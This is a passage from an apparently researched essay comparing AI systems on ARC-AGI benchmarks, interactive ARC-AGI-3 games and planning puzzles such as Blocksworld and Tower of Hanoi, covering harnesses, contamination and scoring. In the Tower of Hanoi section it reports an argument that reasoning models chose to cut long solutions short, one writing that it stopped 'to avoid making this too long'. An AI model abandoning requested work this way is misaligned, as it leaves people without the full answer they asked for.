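Three outputs in the miniature task contain twelve coloured cells in total. Someone could describe them by listing all twelve cells or by stating the rule that produces them from the inputs. The rule is shorter, and it also covers the test grid. CompressARC adjusts its network's weights to reproduce the known grids while storing as little information about them as possible. Ideally, it can do this only by finding the regularity that the examples share. Its answer is the resulting network's output for the missing grid.

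The method solves only about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, so it does poorly on more complex rules. But its 20% on ARC-AGI-1 is remarkable for a network trained on no other puzzle, given that GPT-3 scored zero after training on a large part of the internet.

Other small networks confirm that no special architecture is necessary. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small transformer with a learned code for each puzzle, trained from scratch on the public training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles' examples. The run took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card, and the model scored about as well as TRM on both versions of ARC.

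### Test-time training and narrow networks

ARC Prize calls HRM's method a form of test-time training, which means adjusting a network's weights on the examples of the puzzle it is about to answer. This retraining is automatic and uses only the few examples that any solver would get, which answers the usual complaint that someone has to retrain task-trained networks for every new rule. The retrained network applies a rule that nobody programmed into it. ARC Prize compares this to writing a program, except that training encodes the program in the weights.

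A task-trained network can't learn a new rule if its weights are frozen, but it can learn one from very little data if its training algorithm is allowed to update them. AlphaZero needed millions of games against itself to master a new game, whereas CompressARC needs a few pairs of grids and about 20 minutes.

These systems are also limited to coloured grids and can't read a rule written in a sentence. Like the reshuffled Sudokus, the altered copies supply human knowledge about which changes don't matter. This is little prior knowledge compared with an LLM's training text, so the small networks do well on skill-acquisition efficiency, but their skill is low. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 8% and Vakde's network 7%, while GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

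Test-time training also works with LLMs. The ARChitects team trained an LLM to write out grids as text, then trained it again on each test puzzle's examples. Nguyen and Trinh give its score as 53.5 on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 in the 2024 competition. A common method of test-time training is to hide one example, train the model to predict it from the others, and repeat with a different example hidden. The model thereby practises the rule it will need before it attempts the test grid. A system can use the same examples for both in-context learning and test-time training.

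### Have the LLMs practised?

LLMs' scores warrant the same skepticism, because they may come from practice on ARC puzzles. The best evidence of exposure to ARC is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names unprompted. It could not have worked the colours out from the puzzle, because the choice of colour for each integer is arbitrary, according to ARC Prize's guide for developers.

This shows that the model had encountered ARC material, or something closely related, but not how it solved any given task. A person who had done a hundred ARC puzzles would also know the colours, and would still have to work out the rule of the next one. Familiarity could also help less directly, by leading the model to treat the input as a picture and look for shapes, symmetries and repeated patterns. Without that background, a model would have to discover all this from a bare array of numbers.

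The usual reply to the charge that models memorised the answers is that the tasks used for scoring are hidden. This reply is good, but stronger for some scores than for others. The top LLM scores come from semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize has sent to the companies' servers many times. The private tasks give cleaner evidence. In the 2026 competition, the winning program solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks without an internet connection. If a program running on modest hardware can do that, a leak isn't needed to explain why far larger models scored a few points higher.

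Keeping the test tasks hidden doesn't stop developers from training a model on similar ones. Vakde, who regards ARC as a good test of learning from little data, says the training tasks contain every concept needed for the evaluation tasks. Developers can also generate more tasks by computer. Before the 2025 competition, the team NVARC trained its model on 3.26 million samples, many of them altered copies of artificial puzzles. After practice on this scale, a hidden task still has a new rule, but the format is very familiar to the model and the rule is probably built from familiar parts.

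But more practice doesn't always help. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a program that produced 12,000 rules, checked that no two behaved alike, and generated 95,993 tasks from them. Further training on 1,920 real ARC tasks raised the NVARC model's average score on the semi-private tasks from 28.96% to 31.72%, but adding artificial tasks brought no further improvement. This is weak evidence against the practice explanation, because the model had already trained on millions of samples and the artificial tasks didn't look much like ARC tasks. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10.2% of the artificial pairs, compared with 69.8% in the public evaluation set.

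Another way to check whether a model has learned a rule is to ask it to use the rule in other ways. *PotARCin* (2026) does this with five further tests for each task, called definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. The table shows how four models did on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with results from two runs combined. The first three models ran at a low reasoning setting. The last column shows how often a model would pass all five tests if its failures on them were unrelated.

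| Model | Right output grid | Passed all five tests | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

Claude's figures imply that in at least half of all cases it produced the right grid but failed at least one related test. Some of this is expected, because five tests are harder to pass than one. A model that passes each test independently about 80% of the time will pass all five only about a third of the time. All four models did better than the predictions in the last column, so they tended to succeed or fail on a rule as a whole. Still, they grasped these rules less consistently than their scores for output grids suggest. The tasks were also public, so the models may well have trained on them.

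### The 2026 competition

Every program entered in ARC Prize's competition has twelve hours to attempt all 240 hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. Programs can't use the internet, which excludes models such as GPT-6.2 that run only on their developers' servers. NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks when ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%.

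The reports by Faisal and EconoTimes don't settle whether Chen's system was an LLM, a specialist or a mixture. Faisal credits the year's progress in general to symbolic reasoning and adaptation at test time, but does not describe the winning program. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives no details of it either.

Other systems that fit within the limits trained language models on puzzles. NVARC's 2025 entry started from an LLM trained on ordinary text, a version of Qwen3 with at most 4 billion weights. The team trained it on their millions of samples to produce grids, and the program trained it again on each puzzle during the competition. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, in which LongT5, a language model with only about 200 million weights, was trained on more than 2.3 million artificial tasks.

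Nguyen and Trinh also had success with general reasoning models. They raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on the semi-private tasks from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing the twelve hours better. They started a long first attempt at every test grid before any second attempt, and had the model write a Python program for the rule and check it against the examples. Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights. Each of its layers contains 512 small sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them process each word fragment. Nguyen and Trinh removed the less useful experts to free up memory, and gave the model a tool for checking its programs. The tool uses only the examples that come with each puzzle, so it gives the model no extra information about the rule.

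Faisal mentions a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, the best entry of any kind won with 24.03% on the private tasks. Specialist networks with no language training are therefore improving quickly, and one of them might win.

Chen's system still seems most likely to be a mixture, given how the previous winner worked, but this is a guess. Even a full description might not settle the argument about LLMs and task-trained networks. NVARC's model was first trained on ordinary text, so it began as an LLM. But by the time it answered a puzzle, it had trained on millions of grids and then on that puzzle's examples, and it produced only grids, which made it as specialized as TRM.

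## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of short video games. Unlike ARC's grid puzzles, which come with worked examples of their rules, the games give the player no examples, no instructions and no stated goal. The player can learn about a game only by acting in it and watching what happens. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent also had to discover rules by experiment, but it was given its goal.

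### How the games work

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes turn-based games in which the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action per turn. Depending on the game, the possible actions include pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. LLMs get the grid as text. Their prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to reply.

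In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to change a symbol in several ways before bringing it to a matching object (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025). A new player has to work all of this out.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. As with the ARC puzzles, the designers relied only on knowledge that young children have and left out letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked the games for overlap, treating two as too similar if one program could solve both in half the code that two separate programs would need.

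ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public. ARC Prize made the other 110 harder and deliberately different from the public ones. It uses 55 of them to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions an AI needs compared with people. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the AI finishes the level in $a_l$, its level score is

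$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

up to a cap slightly above 100%. An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with $n$ levels is an average that gives later levels more weight:

$$E = \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. The final score is the average over all games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency.

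Suppose an AI finishes four levels of a six-level game:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0% |

The weighted sum is 1 + 1.28 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.03. Dividing by 21, the sum of the weights, gives a score of about 19%, although the AI finished two-thirds of the levels. Without the squaring it would have scored 29%.

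Only moves in the game count as actions. An AI can reason at any length, or run code, without lowering its score. To save money, ARC Prize stops a commercial model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level, but by then the level would be worth only 4%.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the human baseline was set. Members of the public came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and played games they had never seen, with the same prompt as the models. They received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the players who finished it by number of actions and uses the middle player's count as the baseline.

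The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize switched to the middle player in April 2026, because one lucky early choice could set a standard that good players couldn't match. The switch and a higher cap on level scores together raised results by only about half a percentage point.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each one. Its figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

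This has led to complaints that the test makes people look better than they are. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum user compares it to p-hacking, which means choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result. The complaint has some merit, because people who fail a level aren't counted in that level's baseline, so 100% is well above average human performance. But the baseline can't explain the first results, in which every leading model scored below 1%.

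### A small network that learns by clicking

Before the full launch, ARC Prize released three games and held a competition on three hidden ones. StochasticGoose, a small convolutional network from Tufa Labs, won in August 2025 with a score of 12.58%.

The network learns while it plays. Smit, in *ARC-AGI Challenge 3*, describes its task as predicting whether an action will change the picture. It works roughly like this:

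1. The network takes in the current frame and estimates, for each key and each cell, how likely a press or click is to change something.
2. The program picks an action partly at random, favouring those with high estimates.
3. It compares the next frame with the previous one. Whether the picture changed tells the network if its estimate was right, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights accordingly.

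In one game, StochasticGoose made nearly 350 clicks with no effect before it learned which parts of the screen respond. Learning this way resembles test-time training, except that the network has to produce its own examples by playing.

A change in the picture isn't necessarily progress, however. StochasticGoose learns which actions do something, and still needs luck to find a sequence that wins. It used 255,964 actions in the competition. ARC Prize's results show what that costs under efficiency scoring:

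| Entry | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It (search, no LLM) | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian (uses an LLM) | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

Fluxonian completed fewer than half as many levels as the search program but scored more than twice as high. It didn't win a prize, because the teams were competing to complete the most levels, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*.

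StochasticGoose's style of play would score almost nothing under the current formula. In the game where it made those 350 clicks, people finish the first level in fewer than five actions. A player who needs 350 actions gets at most 0.02% for that level, and ARC Prize would stop a commercial model after about 25 actions. ARC Prize also found that random search could solve some of the preview games too easily, and it designed the later games to prevent this.

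### How language models failed in early 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had six levels, a model that finished only the tutorials at the human pace would score almost 5%, so these models seldom finished even the tutorials at that pace.

ARC Prize then studied 160 replays of two slightly newer models, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

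The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus found within six moves that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never used the two together to copy the pattern shown in the corner.

The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and in other runs models took games for Tetris, Frogger and Pong. They then wasted actions testing the rules of those games. So an LLM's broad training, usually its advantage over a task-trained network, could also mislead it.

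Finally, a model could win a level with a mistaken theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions, on the theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus only adjusted its theory and made no further progress.

Lunt had noticed something similar in 2025, when the LLMs in his board-game tournament kept repeating strategies that didn't work. But the ARC-AGI-3 replays may exaggerate the weakness, because the software around the models discarded much of their reasoning after every move.

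### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly from July onwards. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's list of results, its reports and Faisal's account of the year's standard-harness scores.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
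| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

By November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all close to the maximum score. GPT-6.2 has the highest score overall, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness.

### What each harness keeps between moves

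An LLM retains nothing between requests, so software must resend any earlier information the model needs. In ARC-AGI-3, every move is a new request, and this software, called the harness, determines what information the model has for each move.

The standard harness sends the model the earlier frames and actions, along with the model's own visible replies, which can include notes to itself. As OpenAI described it in July, the harness discards the private reasoning that came before each reply. It also drops the oldest messages when the record passes 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record holds only about 40 frames, while a single late level can take people 50 actions.

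OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out the game again on every move. OpenAI changed two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

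In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and called the second arrangement the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
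| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Retained reasoning can't fully explain the difference. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though there should have been little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain presumably came from compaction. With the standard harness, the model also scored higher with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its working in its visible replies, which this harness keeps.

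### Who gets the credit?

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score and described the benchmark as saturated. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft for journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter's score at maximum effort. The choice between the two figures hardly matters, because all six adapter scores are above 96%.

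The choice of harness matters much more. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, although only Astra had the adapter. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. It adds that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, not of the model OpenAI sells.

The first point is right, but the article's title is overstated. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder hidden ones. The harness can't account for that difference, so most of it must come from the model.

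The adapter also contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3. Any developer can turn on the same features, which only let the model build on its earlier work. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so in that respect the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, and believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it.

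Other harnesses tell the model how to approach the games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, up from 13.3% with the standard one. The model still had to discover the rules, but people had supplied the method, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they told a model how to split SCAN commands.

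Success of this kind may not carry over to other games. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had developed the harness on three games, without access to these two. ARC Prize leaves scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. It published a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves to show how little these scores can mean.

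### Fewer actions than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

This is the closest any of these tests comes to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency in Chollet's sense, because each action is a unit of experience with a new task. By that measure, Astra learned more efficiently than the typical successful player. StochasticGoose, which also learned during play, had used about 14,000 actions per completed level.

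The comparison has limits, though. People had limited time and earned money for solving games, not for using few actions, so trying something was often faster than thinking about it. Astra could reason at length before each move without any penalty. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. The measure also leaves out what Astra learned in training and what the players learned in their lives.

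The replays show how Astra kept track of what it had learned. Its notes used a compact notation that it made up for each game. These are fragments from two games:

```
9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)
extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1
Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west
```

The first line records which cell to click for each operation. The second is a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms, numbered by colour, in a particular order. The third gives the turn, the player's position, the direction it faces, and that it is carrying nothing. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often identified such details without making a plan from them.

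In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against the game. The Schema Network also planned its Breakout moves from rules it had learned, but its designers had built in the idea of objects. Astra instead wrote its own programs for each game.

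### The 2026 competition

Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with StochasticGoose, also won the full ARC-AGI-3 competition in December 2026, with a score of 72.56%. No one claimed the $700,000 grand prize. The winning programs can run offline.

By then the team had replaced its small network with an LLM. Its June entry, The Duck, used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights. When The Duck won a mid-competition prize, ARC Prize described how it worked. The Duck treats a game as a programming problem. It stores the game's state in Python variables, writes and runs code, takes an action and examines the result. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on a region. Tufa Labs may have changed the model before the final round.

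Like the standard harness, the Duck discards its oldest messages when its context is full, but it can also keep information in its Python session. Tufa Labs reported that hand-made tools lowered the Duck's performance. The gains came from better base models and the ability to process images. This suggests the harness helped mostly by giving the model room to work.

The scores of 12.58% and 72.56% aren't comparable, since both the games and the scoring had changed. But the second and third entries in June also used an LLM, Gemma 4 31B, which can process images, whereas the best entry in 2025 was a network trained only on which clicks had worked.

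### Models that solve the puzzles but not the games

Some LLMs still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%. If success on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles showed a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, more of that success should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3's games.

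In the technical report, ARC Prize suggests that this is because leading models have been trained heavily on tasks like the grid puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it.

Inkling's result is compatible with this, but there are other possible explanations. Unlike the puzzles, the games also require exploring and keeping track of what has happened. The harness may also have lowered Inkling's score, though it can't be the main obstacle for every model, since Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard one. The result does show that being an LLM is not enough to learn these games, since some models can learn them while others that do almost as well on puzzles can't.

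The high scores raise the same suspicion, because developers had more than five months between the launch and Astra's result and could have trained their models on imitation games. The technical report names this as a danger, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to rule it out. Such training would help less here than on the puzzles, because ARC Prize built the hidden games to differ from the public ones. A well-practised model would have learned to try each key and look for a goal, but it would still have to work out the rules of each new game.

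The games are also simpler than most unfamiliar situations. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A player can therefore often settle a question with one experiment. Each level has a definite end, and the full set of actions is known from the start. ARC Prize points out that these closed games don't represent how open-ended the real world is. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

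## Planning puzzles with changed words and longer solutions

A planning puzzle gives the solver a goal and, unlike ARC-AGI-3, all the rules at the start. The solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Skeptics have relied heavily on two experiments with such puzzles. One replaces a puzzle's words with unrelated ones, and the other makes its solution longer. The logic stays the same in both, but the models of the time did far worse.

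### One problem in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a classic puzzle about stacking blocks on a table. *ARBOR* (2026) reproduces the prompt from PlanBench, the test that made the puzzle popular with LLM researchers. The solver holds one block at a time. It can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block only if nothing is on top of it. It can then put the block down on the table or stack it on another block that has nothing on top.

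Suppose A is on B, B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. A is in the way, so it has to move first:

```
Blocksworld           Mystery Blocksworld
unstack A from B      feast A from B
put down A            succumb A
pick up B             attack B
stack B on C          overcome B from C
```

The right-hand column shows the same plan in Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the puzzle's terms with unrelated words. The goal is now "B craves C". The prompt still gives all the rules, but they sound strange. For example, the solver can attack an object only when the facts called "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true.

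### GPT-4 and o1

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, it solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of the disguised ones. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, but it still solved only about 20% of the ordinary ones.

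A year later, no ordinary LLM had reached 5% on the disguised problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested o1-preview, a preview version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, within a week of its release. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of a set that used random strings in place of words.

It also did badly on long problems and impossible ones. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers made another test of 100 problems that were impossible because of an added contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible, and for 54 it produced a full plan that couldn't work.

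For comparison, they ran Fast Downward, a classical planner, which takes the rules in a formal language and searches for a plan. It solved all 600 problems in each of the three vocabularies, taking about a quarter of a second per problem.

### What the drop shows

A solver that used only the stated rules would do equally well with any vocabulary, as Fast Downward did. GPT-4's drop is therefore good evidence that it relied on the familiar words. When Valmeekam and colleagues put the translation in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose only to 10%, although it could have used the translation to turn each disguised problem back into an ordinary one.

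Familiar words can help a solver to reason, because anyone who knows what "stack" means needs less effort to keep track of the rules. The drop therefore does not show that GPT-4 had memorised the answers to the ordinary problems. A model whose score drops may still be able to reason without familiar words, and its score on the disguised problems is better evidence of whether it can. GPT-4 solved almost none of these, but o1-preview still solved half, and a solver that guessed would rarely find a valid plan.

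The replacement words can also make a puzzle harder. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 four-block puzzles, each reworded in 15 ways. The model solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary words, but between 5% and 47% in the reworded versions. It did worst when the replacement words were logically related, as "plant" and "harvest" are, and better when they were unrelated. Since the puzzles were otherwise identical, much of the drop must come from the replacement words' usual meanings.

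The researchers also examined the numbers that represent each action inside the network. As the model reasoned, its encoding of "attack" became more like its encodings of the words that meant "pick up" in the other disguises. When the researchers inserted encodings from late in the model's reasoning at an early stage, accuracy rose from 33% to as much as 43%. So the model was learning what the words meant in this puzzle, which helped it find the answer.

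When the puzzle's words were replaced with random strings, QwQ-32B recognised Blocksworld and translated the puzzle back after about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that its training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld. Random strings may be the easiest disguise to recognise, even though they seem to be the purest test of reasoning.

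### Newer models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new, much harder tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld with up to 477 blocks, the box-pushing game Sokoban, and elevator scheduling. Each LLM had one attempt per task and no tools. The planners had 30 minutes per task. The table shows how many tasks each LLM and planner solved.

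| Solver | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the puzzles once the words were changed, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer. Recognising the disguised puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's smaller drop. In its reasoning, Gemini often identified the puzzle in four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, but it solved seven fewer tasks in those four kinds and also seven fewer in the four it never recognised.

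The planner remained far ahead on some tasks. It solved all 45 elevator problems, while Gemini solved 36, and it typically needs seconds on a single processor core. LLMs are also not the only systems that can take in new rules, which complicates the usual contrast between them and specialists. A classical planner isn't a neural network and learns nothing, yet it accepts the rules of any puzzle that someone can write in its formal language. An LLM can take the rules in plain English as well.

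Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan. In most of their problems, the blocks for the goal tower start in separate stacks and the lowest one is already on the table. If the tower has $m$ blocks and block $b$ starts with $d_b$ blocks on top of it, the shortest plan has

$$C = \sum_b 2d_b + 2(m-1)$$

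actions. Each block in the way takes two actions to remove, and each block of the tower except the lowest takes two to place. In the small example above, this gives 2 + 2 = 4.

Gemini found shortest plans for some towers of more than 100 blocks. It also did so when the researchers rewrote the puzzle as an abstract graph problem, which disguises it far more than changing the words does. In that form, Gemini began to fail at about 90 blocks and failed consistently after 150. The paper describes the model's precision as near-perfect, but also reports that Gemini solved only about 58% of the ordinary series and found the shortest plan for 21%. The latter share fell to 10% when two blocks of the tower started in the same stack, because simply clearing and stacking was then no longer the shortest method.

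### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known test of longer solutions. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. It moves one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one.
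- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld in which the solver merges two stacks into one.

They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a single illegal move counted as failure. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. All of them failed almost every time once the puzzles reached about eight discs in Hanoi, four checkers of each colour, or three pairs in River Crossing.

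Two findings made the collapse seem due to more than the puzzles' difficulty. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write much more. Even when the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt, the models failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, called the result "pretty devastating to LLMs".

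### Did the models run out of room?

Hanoi solutions get long very quickly, so defenders replied that the models had simply hit their output limits. Some arithmetic can test this.

Let $M(n)$ be the fewest moves for $n$ discs. The largest disc can move to the target peg only when all the others are on the spare peg. Getting them there takes $M(n-1)$ moves, moving the largest disc takes one, and putting the others back on top takes another $M(n-1)$:

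$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1$$

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Adding 1 to both sides gives $M(n)+1 = 2\,(M(n-1)+1)$, so $M(n)+1$ doubles with each added disc, and $M(n) = 2^n - 1$.

Lawsen (2025) estimates in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that writing a move takes about 10 tokens. Claude and DeepSeek's models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
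|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The limit makes 13 discs impossible, and Apple's revised version leaves out puzzles with more than 12. But the limit can't explain failure at eight discs, where the list of moves uses only 4% of it. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but argues that the models chose to cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

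Another possible explanation is that the models made random slips, which add up over a long solution, but these cannot alone explain the drop in Claude's success rate between seven discs and eight. If the chance of a slip on each move were constant, the success rate with eight discs would be about the square of the rate with seven, because the solution is about twice as long. Claude solved just under 80% of the seven-disc puzzles, so it should have solved about 60% of those with eight, but it solved almost none.

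Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error with eight discs usually came within the first 50 moves, long before the model could have reached its output limit. This is a strong reply to the claim about output limits but a weaker one to Lawsen's claim about giving up, because a model that listed moves without working them out would also go wrong early.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed at around eight discs. This counts against Lawsen's explanation, because no single answer was long. However, each request gave the model only the current position, so it had to work out each time where it was in the procedure, much as GPT-5.6 did with the standard harness in ARC-AGI-3.

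### River crossings that nobody could solve

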